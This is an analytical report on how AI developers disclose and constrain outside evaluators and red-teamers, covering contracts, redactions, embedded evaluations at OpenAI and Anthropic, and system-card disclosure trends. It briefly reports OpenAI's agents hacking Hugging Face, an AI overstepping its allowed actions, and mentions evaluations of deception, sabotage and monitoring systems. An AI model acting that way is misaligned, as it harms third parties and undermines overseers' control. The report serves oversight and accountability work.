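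Evaluators can also refuse to give a formal assessment, as Apollo Research did after examining a version of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A developer that can choose its evaluators therefore can't always control what they will endorse, though a refusal is of little use to the public unless somebody discloses it.

Government institutes presumably don't depend on developers for their budgets, but they do depend on them for early access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. For one exercise, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released product. OpenAI credits an "expert team" that combined knowledge of cybersecurity and AI agent security, a better description of expertise than most cards give.

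### Who may publish, and who may redact?

The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published give it considerable power over results from an unreleased model. The outside assessor may use its work for non-commercial research or teaching if it discloses no confidential information and gets OpenAI's written approval before publication. Confidential information includes the outputs of "non-public models" and anything the assessor created by using them, so the assessor's own findings are confidential to OpenAI before launch.

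The restriction loosens when the model is released, because under the contract, whether a model is non-public depends on its status on the proposed publication date. This fits METR's statement that it could freely publish what depended only on public information. Testers of a helpful-only version gain less freedom, because the developer may never release that version. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, but by then most readers will have moved on to later models.

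The same excerpts make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator that doesn't mention its pay or OpenAI's right of approval may not be free to do so. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so other contracts may differ, but it would be hasty to blame an evaluator for not disclosing its terms.

Redactions are easier to evaluate if someone outside the company has seen the full text. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark where this evidence had influenced its conclusions. For the corresponding report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, so readers who could not see the redacted passages could still read an outsider's opinion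 of whether Anthropic was right to withhold them.

A short statement about redactions can help readers judge how independent the testers were. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Near the beginning, METR states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Developers can influence an evaluator's report in ways that redactions don't show. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The evaluators also changed the report's organisation, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said the report lost nothing else that mattered to their conclusions,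 defended their findings, and spoke well of the access they eventually got. But they also said that, when drafting and redacting the report, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This admission is probably the best direct evidence of how dependence can affect an evaluator. METR, at least, had no fee to lose, but both organisations were worried about future access, including other people's.

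### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems or staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". The Indian Express, citing Reuters' unnamed sources, reports that both companies were nevertheless seeking strict editorial control on October 5. By October 8, Anthropic appeared to have become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

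More is public about the staffing and terms of the resulting arrangements than system cards usually disclose. The table combines The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research that thezvi quotes. For METR's November agreement, the table lists the general publication terms that OpenAI gave for all four of its evaluators.

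| Arrangement | Staff | Time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | One from each | July 21 to August 11, 2026 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 15 | Six | Not given | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
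| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, with redaction of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI, announced in November | Not given | Not given | Model versions and records from one large training run | After redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November | Not given | Six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and researchers | No public results on models used only internally |
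| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced in November | Not given | Not given | Internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

#### One researcher each

The work by METR and Redwood Research in July and August tested both the arrangement itself and OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the building. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. OpenAI told Reuters in October that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, so either its practice changed or this trial was an exception.

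METR had already done something similar at Anthropic. A March 2026 post in METR's *Updates* describes one staff member spending three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Each of these descriptions gives the number of testers, their employer and how long they worked in a single sentence.

#### Three tiers at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the evaluator much more freedom. The six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

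CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to evaluators. UA.News describes the same three categories as material Anthropic may remove from publications. Both may be true, but evaluators can judge whether confidential information affects a conclusion only if they have seen it.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. This gives SecureBio a chance to earn trust, but it also means Anthropic will make that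 decision after seeing what SecureBio wrote.

Anthropic defends the lowest tier as a way for new evaluators to learn how its models work and establish a relationship. But SecureBio is not new to the field and had already published a review of the previous risk report. Anthropic has also announced work with Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face. It says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, so the list of evaluators may change sooner than the tiers.

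#### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics argue that the agreements of November 16 fall well short. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. In the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI promises Apollo and Transluce contact with researchers but doesn't mention it for METR's first assessment.

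Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo can also explain the effect of redactions, which OpenAI may not demand merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers can therefore learn that something is missing, which they usually can't learn from a system card.

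The other evaluators have narrower jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its own researchers as the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may be very good, but an evaluator who reports mainly to the developer provides a different kind of assurance from one who reports to the public.

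OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who may have grievances, were less hopeful. One of them, Tomek Korbak, knew at first hand how such an investigation worked because he had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have real employee-level access, rather than being hired for a specific job.

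Developers fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, and METR works inside two competing companies. METR also disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, one involving a stolen API key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Escorts and company laptops seem a proportionate response to such risks. Preventing an evaluator from saying that a redaction exists is harder to justify, because saying so need not reveal what was redacted.

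### Does familiarity help or harm?

An evaluator that repeatedly works for the same developer may come to depend on it. The developer can reward a tactful report with another contract, more access or a place in a higher tier. The developer does not need to make threats, because the evaluator can see which of its competitors get invited back. Over time, the evaluator's staff may also come to share the developer's assumptions about which risks are worth testing.

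But outsiders who stay longer can also learn things they would miss on a short visit. The Indian Express reports that METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation but ended up spending six, over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have based their conclusions on poorer evidence, and a card could still have described the investigation as independent.

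The same investigation supports both views, because METR and Redwood also admitted that concern for future access had shaped their choices. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more encouraging. By May 2026 it had published two such reviews, and a METR staff member had spent three weeks inside Anthropic. METR (2026) then reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access five months later.

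Repeated contact did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic in public, and the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. But this is one case, and METR is a well-funded nonprofit that says it takes no payment, so it is weak evidence about a company that needs the next contract to pay its staff.

Even the most independent evaluator can review only a limited amount of material. In comments collected by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His employer may give him a commercial interest in larger audits, but his point about volume is sound. The term "embedded evaluations" also obscures how much the effort varies. If everyone worked full time, the METR and Redwood exercise at OpenAI amounted to six person-weeks, while Apollo's six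 people over four months would amount to about 100, roughly seventeen times as much.

### What a name tells the reader

Readers who know an evaluator's name can look up its earlier reports, its statements about funding, and whether it has published anything a developer would not have liked. They may need to search under more than one name, since Irregular used to be called Pattern Labs and METR began as ARC Evals. Readers can also ask the organisation about the terms it worked under, although it may not be free to answer.

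Readers can't tell from a tester's name what terms it worked under, because the same tester can have different terms for different jobs. Over a few months of 2026, METR needed OpenAI's approval for one report, published only a summary of another, and obtained an agreement with Anthropic that rules out a veto. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish its current review, but says it released its report on GPT-5.5 independently of OpenAI.

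A reader also can't tell from an organisation's name who did the work. OpenAI describes the expertise of the CAISI team that tested ChatGPT Agent, but not its size. The specialisms of METR's six-person team at Anthropic are not public. Apollo plans to examine training data, test results and records of how OpenAI uses its models internally, which require rather different skills. According to its announcement, as quoted by thezvi, Apollo will assign six people to this work, but it doesn't specify which of those skills any of them has.

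## Have named testers given way to unnamed "external experts"?

Four aspects of disclosure can change separately: whether a developer names individual testers, whether it names organisations, whether it gives a headcount, and how closely it describes the testers' expertise. The claim that developers used to name the outsiders who tested a model, and now mention only "external experts", "expert red-teamers" or "third parties", does not distinguish between them.

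Named testers have given way to unnamed experts only in OpenAI's case, where system cards stopped listing individuals. Google had not named its testers to begin with, and did not identify even its outside organisations until late 2025. Between 2022 and 2026, more developers began to name the organisations that tested their models, while headcounts of outside red-teamers became rarer and descriptions of their expertise stayed vague. Recent cards do mention unnamed experts, usually alongside named organisations. At OpenAI, these experts are mostly the people who attacked the safeguards.

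### Twelve documents, four facts

The table below covers an early, a middle and a recent document from each developer. It includes outside testers and groups that mixed outsiders with staff. It leaves out people who only set a human baseline, gave advice, used the product or took part in an uplift trial. Each fact counts as absent, general or specific:

- **Number.** "Several experts" is general, and so is a count of organisations. A number of people is specific, even a rounded one.
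- **Expertise.** A field, a skill or the subject of the test is general ("experts in biology"). A relevant qualification, or a number of people for each field, is specific ("12 virologists with doctorates").
- **Affiliation.** A type of employer is general ("commercial organisations"). The name of an employer or evaluator is specific. The word "external" on its own counts as absent.
- **Recruitment.** A phrase about the route or the criterion is general. An account of how the developer found and chose the testers is specific.

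A document that covers several campaigns gets the best code that any of them earned.

| Document | Number | Expertise | Affiliation | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | Specific | General | Specific | General |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2024) | Specific | General | Specific | Absent |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (2026) | Absent | General | Specific | Absent |
| Anthropic, crowdworker study (2022) | Specific | General | General | Specific |
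| Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) | Specific | General | General | Specific |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Absent | General | Specific | General |
| Google, Gemini 1.0 (2023) | General | General | Absent | General |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Absent | General | General | General |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Absent | General | Absent | Absent |
| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | Specific | General | General | Absent |
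| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Meta, Muse Spark (2026) | Absent | General | Specific | Absent |

Three of the four early documents give the number of red-teamers, compared with two of the middle ones and none of the recent ones. More of the recent documents name organisations: three do, compared with one early document and one middle one. GPT-4's code for affiliation is based on a single evaluator, the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. None of the twelve documents gives specific details of the red-teamers' expertise, although several of the same developers give the degrees of people who took a test so that their results could be compared with the model's.

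Some of these codes rely on assessments by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The Institute found no mention of outside testing before release for Llama 4, so that row is empty. For Muse Spark, its *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists eight outside organisations and notes that Meta's report summarises the findings of one of them, Apollo Research. The row for Gemini 3 Pro covers only the model card and the safety report, but Google named the testers in its launch announcement.

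#### How fragile the codes are

The Anthropic rows are the weakest evidence of a trend. The crowdworker study and *Constitutional Classifiers* are research papers, and researchers have to describe their participants. Without those papers, the evidence for a fall in headcounts comes only from OpenAI and Meta. Using the card for Mythos Preview, an earlier model of 2026, would also have given Anthropic a recent headcount, since an online summary of that card mentions at least 12 expert red-teamers.

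Excluding uplift trials also makes Anthropic's disclosure look less specific. If the 25 people in the two trials for Mythos 5 counted as testers, that row would be specific for both number and expertise, since Anthropic gives the number of participants and many of their degrees. They are excluded because they did not try to make the model misbehave, but a reader who wants to know how many people worked with the model might reasonably count them.

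The strict rule on expertise rates GPT-4o "general", even though OpenAI listed 26 fields for its testers. The GPT-5.5 card gets the same rating for the single word "expert". A more lenient rule would move GPT-4o and Llama 2 up to "specific", and disclosure of expertise would then show a decline at OpenAI and Meta. The lenient rule probably describes those two developers more accurately, but the strict one does show that no developer has matched individual testers to fields.

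Using the GPT-6 Astra card instead of the GPT-5.5 card would raise OpenAI's latest codes for number and recruitment from absent to general, because in the Astra card OpenAI gives the number of private red-teaming organisations (four) and mentions its longstanding relationships with them. It does not give the number of people.

### Fewer people, more organisations

OpenAI thanked 97 red-teamers by name for GPT-4o. Its card for GPT-5.5, published less than two years later, names organisations instead. Readers lost less than the figure suggests, since they could not tell which of the 97 had tested what. But an individual can publicly disagree with the developer's account, while a firm under contract will usually give one official answer.

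OpenAI may now hire firms for work it once invited professors to do. That would explain the missing names, since it would be natural to name the firm, and the firm's staff may prefer to stay anonymous. The missing headcounts would still need another explanation, because a firm can easily supply the number of people it assigned.

The two latest editions of the Future of Life Institute's index allow a rough count of the outside organisations that tested models before release. The institute draws on published documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic's list went from two organisations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to one for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's went from nine for GPT-5 to five for GPT-5.5, not counting METR, which the institute marks as not directly involved with that model. Google's went from none for Gemini 2.5 Pro to three for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Meta's from none for Llama 4 to eight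 for Muse Spark.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 entries contain 11 names of testing organisations in total, and its July 2026 entries contain 17. The increase comes entirely from the two developers that had named none in 2025. Naming organisations has become normal across the industry, but the companies that already did so now list fewer.

The lists may be shorter for reasons other than reduced openness. Apollo Research, the organisation missing from Anthropic's newer entry, had declined to give a formal assessment of a version of Claude Opus 4.6 a few months earlier. Opus 4.7 was also less capable than Mythos Preview, and developers tend to save outside testing for their strongest models. Anthropic named UK AISI, METR, Andon Labs and Deloitte in the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

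Naming testers doesn't mean that the testing got deeper. Google named no outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the longest continuous access it gave an outside evaluator before release was between three and five weeks. It named three organisations for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the Future of Life Institute puts the longest continuous access before that release at between two and three weeks.

The index also supports the codes for expertise and number. The institute's definition of good practice includes the "identity and qualifications of external parties", yet its entries for these four developers, in both editions, do not give any tester's qualifications or the number of people involved. The institute may have left such details out, though it included query limits and rules on data retention. OpenAI nevertheless came first in the institute's 2026 grades for risk assessment, partly for its "diverse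 engagement with external testing", so a developer can evidently do well in this index without describing the people who did the testing.

### The missing names at OpenAI

The institute's two entries for OpenAI also show which names disappeared. The table sorts them by subject. Irregular was formerly called Pattern Labs.

| What outsiders tested | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
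| Dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks | SecureBio, Pattern Labs, CAISI, UK AISI | SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI |
| Deception, sabotage and loss of control | Apollo Research, METR | Apollo Research |
| Jailbreaks, safeguards and harmful content | Gray Swan, FAR.AI, Microsoft, CAISI, UK AISI | UK AISI, unnamed "external red-teamers" |

Only Pattern Labs' name changed in the first row. Most of the lost names are in the last row. For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute credits Gray Swan with testing prompt injections and jailbreaks related to biological weapons, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, with stress-testing the biological safeguards and the system as a whole. Microsoft's red team tested several kinds of harmful content. The GPT-5.5 entry lists "external red-teamers (cybersecurity)" instead of these three groups.

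This is the best evidence for the original claim, because OpenAI went from named testers to unnamed ones for similar work within eight months. However, some of the GPT-5 names may come from OpenAI's survey answers rather than its card, so OpenAI may have told the institute more than it told the public. The unnamed testers of GPT-5.5 could also include the same three organisations. The Astra card that September named Gray Swan again, for its prompt injection tests, but did not name the four private organisations that looked for jailbreaks.

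OpenAI's vague wording is concentrated in safeguards testing, but there is little sign that this holds across the industry. For Muse Spark, the Future of Life Institute lists Scale AI as the tester of resistance to harmful requests and Handshake AI as the tester of robustness to jailbreaks. Both are commercial firms, so firms that attack safeguards do not always need anonymity. Anthropic named UK AISI as a tester of its cyber safeguards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but used some of its vaguest wording for a panel of chemists who worked with a version of the model that had no safeguards.

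The number of testers still matters more in safeguards testing, where results are usually negative, than in tests of dangerous abilities. If a named government institute finds a dangerous ability, readers can assess that result even without knowing how many people did the testing.

### Counting campaigns instead of cards

GPT-5.5 is coded as "specific" on affiliation because its card names five evaluators. If each subject is counted separately, the card describes nine campaigns that involved, or may have involved, outsiders. SecureBio and CAISI each tested the model on biology, and CAISI, Irregular and UK AISI each tested it on cyberattacks. Apollo Research examined deception, and UK AISI also attacked the cyber safeguards. Unnamed experts ran the other two campaigns, one on the biological safeguards and one on the cyber safeguards.

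OpenAI named the testers in seven of the nine campaigns. It named them in all six on the model's abilities and its tendency to deceive, but in only one of the three on safeguards. The code for the card as a whole does not show this difference, because a card needs only one campaign with well-identified testers to receive that code.

Counting by campaign instead of by card also makes the loss of headcounts look smaller. The GPT-4o card describes three outside exercises: the large red-teaming campaign and the assessments by METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI gave a headcount only for the first. By campaign, then, OpenAI went from one headcount in three to none in nine, whereas by card it went from a full headcount to none. The decline is real, but even in 2024 OpenAI described the testers well for only one campaign and was already naming evaluators without counting their staff.

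Google's recent record looks worse when counted by campaign. Its Gemini 3 announcement names UK AISI, which had early access, and three organisations that made independent assessments. It doesn't link any of the four to a subject, so readers can't match any of them to a campaign. The institute's entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro also lists three names and four areas of risk, from weapons to manipulation, without showing who covered which.

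Campaigns are the better unit for judging evidence but a poor one for measuring effort. A week of open-ended questions from SecureBio counts the same as six months of attacks by a team of thirty would. The total also depends partly on how campaigns are divided. Counting all of CAISI's work on GPT-5.5 as one campaign would reduce the total to eight, with six named.

### What studies of documentation have found

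Researchers have compared model documentation across companies, but mostly to answer other questions. The study closest to this one is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. One indicator is whether a developer discloses the parties it contracted to evaluate a model's risks. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 answers, agreed on 89.4% of them, and settled the rest by discussion.

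Five developers, including Anthropic for Claude 4 and OpenAI for o3, named outside parties. Google did not for Gemini 2.5, nor did Meta for Llama 4. This matches the affiliation codes in the Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 rows and fits the institute's finding that Google and Meta began to name organisations only later. It also fills a gap in the Anthropic rows by showing that the company was naming outside parties by May 2025, with Claude 4.

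The index can't show whether naming had become more or less common by then, because this indicator was new in 2025. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. A developer also gets one point for naming a firm whether or not it gives the number and qualifications of the firm's testers, so an index of this kind wouldn't reflect the fall in headcounts.

Wan and colleagues did find some like-for-like losses. Meta's total score fell by 23 points in a year, partly because it published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. OpenAI's fell from 49 to 35. Neither score measures how companies describe their testers, and the change of indicators explains part of both declines. Still, Meta's disclosure in the table above also dipped. It gave a headcount but named no organisations in 2023, gave neither in 2025, and named organisations but gave no headcount in 2026.

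*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025), the largest study of changes over time, examined 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 sources from afterwards. It scored what each reported on seven subjects, such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. Developers' own reporting was sparse, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. The study leaves out joint evaluations with bodies such as UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, because those mostly concern dangers outside its seven subjects. The decline it found is therefore not evidence for or against the view that naming organisations has become more common.

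In interviews, developers told Reuel and colleagues that they give such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures help a product win users or satisfy a rule, which suggests a reason for the pattern. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, as the Future of Life Institute summarises them, call for a statement of the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Naming the evaluators is an easy way to comply, and a familiar name also reassures customers. A developer gains nothing under those provisions by adding that four of the testers were virologists. This is a guess about motives, and it can't be the full explanation, because OpenAI was naming evaluators before any of these laws applied.

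Reed and colleagues marked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard and had only an overall impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. Their study covers chemical and biological benchmarks. Their impression is compatible with the table, where recent cards give more detail than earlier ones about the people who take or grade benchmarks, but no more about red-teamers.

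The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that more companies were running external evaluations, but that external reviews were still "far from independent". More outside testing would by itself lead to more organisations being named, so part of the increase in names may reflect more testing rather than a greater willingness among developers to identify their testers.

### What can mislead the comparison

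The most common mistake in coding system cards is to mark a fact absent when it is disclosed elsewhere. OpenAI put the names of its 97 testers at the end of the GPT-4o card, far from the section on red-teaming, and Google named its outside testers of Gemini 3 in an announcement. Other facts appear only in the institute's survey. OpenAI answered there that it had no financial ties to CAISI, UK AISI or METR, but did not mention Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio. Google answered that it pays its outside evaluators and checks their independence first.

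An "absent" in any table like the one above is less certain than a "specific", because even a careful search misses things. For six companies that submitted no report of their own, Wan and colleagues had people and an AI agent search separately for the same information. On average, the agent found relevant material that the people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the people found material that the agent had missed on eight.

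Section headings are little help in finding information about external testers because they vary so much. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation for five frontier models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, and counted 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A reader who searched every card for "external red teaming" would find OpenAI's section for GPT-4o but miss work that Google reports under external safety testing.

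Cards also change after publication, as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did. That revision would not change the card's affiliation code under the rules used here, because "third party external testers" does not identify a type of employer. A comparison is safer if it gives the date of each version.

Anthropic's system cards more than doubled in length between May 2025 and June 2026, which left more room for names. If a developer lengthens a card by adding a section for each evaluator, the card will name more evaluators even if it describes each campaign in no more detail than before. The added length also makes dropping headcounts harder to excuse, since a headcount takes up half a line.

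Finally, a system card may lack a headcount because no human testers took part. Automated methods outnumber human ones by five to one in the 228 works on red-teaming that Feffer and colleagues reviewed. Those are mostly research publications, not system cards, but developers have also moved toward automation. The three codes don't distinguish a campaign with no human testers from one whose testers the developer left out. The automated tests of Claude Haiku 5.5, for which Anthropic explained the lack of human experts, would get "absent" for number, as would the unnamed attackers of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

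## What would an adequate account of the testers contain?

An adequate account would let readers judge how much weight to give a test result without identifying any of the testers. For most campaigns, a developer could write one in a short paragraph.

### The case for saying more

*Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) argues that nobody can judge what a red team's findings imply without knowing the team's selection criteria, composition, incentives, expertise and resources. In its example of a healthcare chatbot, engineers from a rival company might find different faults from academics, and both would probably explore different concerns from advocates for underserved patients. If a red team found no faults, a hospital considering buying the chatbot would want to know which of these groups had tested it.

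Fuller disclosure could also protect the testers. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, four Microsoft researchers (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) write that the public knows "precious little" about who does this work or how it affects them psychologically. They observe that companies outsource red-teaming to vendors, often overseas, where it is harder to trace the workers and defend their rights. They also write that companies may compensate experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of a model instead of money. These would be reasons to disclose who recruited and paid the testers even if a tester's background never affected a result.

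An adequate account would also help readers judge whose idea of harm the testing reflects. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. The researchers ask whose interests red-teaming protects and who gets to define bad behaviour by a model. Readers can't begin to answer either question for a particular model if they know nothing about who tested it.

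The best argument for publishing names as well comes from GPT-4, several of whose testers later spoke in public. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Financial Times (2023) that she had not expected such detailed instructions when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems. She and other security testers also found that the answers became considerably safer during testing. Many of the testers told the newspaper that OpenAI's assessment had been rigorous, but Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that such testing had to go further. Heather Frase of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, had tested whether the model could help criminals, and called for a public ledger of incidents. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, described his work on the red team and his dealings with OpenAI's board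 in an interview that 80,000 Hours later broadcast.

The public learned from these accounts that the testers disagreed about whether the testing was enough, which a headcount can't convey. However, testers can speak up without being named in a system card, if their contracts allow it. OpenAI requires members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts it may call on, to work under a non-disclosure agreement.

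### An invented example

Suppose a system card's only sentence on outside testing is "External experts tested the model." That sentence and the fuller version below are invented and don't describe any real developer, model or contractor.

> *Invented example:* Twenty-four external testers worked a total of 480 hours. Eighteen of them held doctorates in relevant fields. Four testers worked 320 of those hours. Contractor X recruited and paid 20 of the 24.

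The short version would be true even if only two people had tested the model for an afternoon. The fuller version is four sentences long, and readers can infer a good deal from it.

| What the reader wants to know | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per tester | 480 ÷ 24 | 20 hours |
| Share of testers with relevant doctorates | 18 ÷ 24 | 75% |
| Share of the hours worked by four people | 320 ÷ 480 | Two-thirds |
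| Average time for those four | 320 ÷ 4 | 80 hours |
| Average time for the other 20 | 160 ÷ 20 | 8 hours |
| Share of testers whom the contractor recruited and paid | 20 ÷ 24 | 83% |

Four testers did about two weeks' full-time work each and the other 20 did about a day each, so hardly anyone worked close to the average of 20 hours. Measured by hours, the effective number of testers is at most about nine.

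The account still doesn't show how much of the work was done by the 75% of testers who had doctorates. The four busiest testers could all be among the six without a relevant doctorate, or they could all have one. If the four busiest worked equal hours to one another, as did the rest, testers with doctorates did 30% of the work in the first case and 90% in the second. Adding "three of the four busiest held doctorates" would settle the figure at 75%.

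Similarly, the four testers whom the contractor did not recruit may be the four who did most of the work. If so, the contractor's recruits supplied only a third of the hours, and readers would need to know how the developer found the other four. The phrase "relevant fields" is also vague, because a chemist and a virologist would notice different things.

Neither these calculations nor the additions that would improve the account require naming the testers, so most objections to disclosure, which are about naming people, would not apply.

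### The costs, and how to limit them

#### Harassment and credit

Naming testers could expose them to harassment, and criminals might seek out someone known for getting weapons advice out of a model. In OpenAI's white paper, Ahmad and colleagues list six limitations and risks of red-teaming, including psychological harm to testers and the spread of dangerous techniques, but they do not mention this danger. The fear is still reasonable, and the simplest answer is to leave the names out. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the circumstances of an evaluation, calls for disclosure of evaluators' expertise, background, selection and pay, but accepts anonymised and grouped information about their backgrounds because of privacy concerns.

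Compulsory anonymity also has a drawback. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares red-teamers with content moderators, who screen disturbing posts for social media companies, often under non-disclosure agreements and with little public recognition. Some moderators came to feel that their ability to do the work meant something was wrong with them, and the paper cites research that found similar experiences among red-teamers. Some testers choose to speak openly. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, for example, wrote in the Boston Globe under their own names about the "deep emotional toll" of the work.

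A developer can offer to name the testers who want credit. It should ask them after the work is finished and paid for, so that nobody agrees for fear of losing the fee. OpenAI's list of 97 names for GPT-4o shows that this is practical, at least for a consumer product. People who test a model on nerve agents may well prefer not to be named, and they should be able to refuse without giving a reason.

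#### Staff whose identity is secret

Some testers work for governments and can't be named. Even the size of a small team might reveal an agency's capacity to a hostile state. A developer could instead name the agency, give the team's size as a range, such as "between five and ten people", and put the rest in a confidential record. McCaslin and colleagues recommend something similar for sensitive details of benchmarks.

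Some developers already promise different amounts of information to different audiences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the safety policies of 12 developers. Anthropic scored highest on sharing evaluation results, at 77%, with commitments to inform the public, government bodies, its own staff and its board. Developers could give regulators a full record of testers under similar commitments. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) want serious concerns that a company leaves unresolved to reach a government body eventually. That body would be better able to act if it already knew who had done the testing.

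With a confidential record, the public has to trust both the developer that wrote it and the regulator that read it. In the comparison, which predates Anthropic's 2026 agreement with METR, all 12 developers scored zero on letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference. It would therefore be sensible for the regulator to get the record from the testers' employer as well as from the developer.

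*Evaluation Cards* (2026), another reporting proposal, mentions cryptographic commitments as a safeguard when evaluators can't publish everything. For testers, this would mean publishing a short code computed from the confidential file. The code would no longer match if anyone later changed the file, but it wouldn't prove that the file was accurate to begin with. *Evaluation Cards* also calls for evaluators to explain how they weigh transparency against security, privacy and misuse, so readers would at least learn why a detail was missing.

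#### Small fields

Removing names may not be enough in a specialism where everyone knows everyone else. *Putting Privacy to the Test* (2026), on anonymising research data, warns that an attacker can combine several sources to identify someone. Ren and colleagues, for example, do not name their 17 interviewees but report that two were women and one was an expert in risk and crisis management. Neither fact identifies anyone on its own, but if the expert were one of the two women, her colleagues could probably guess who she was.

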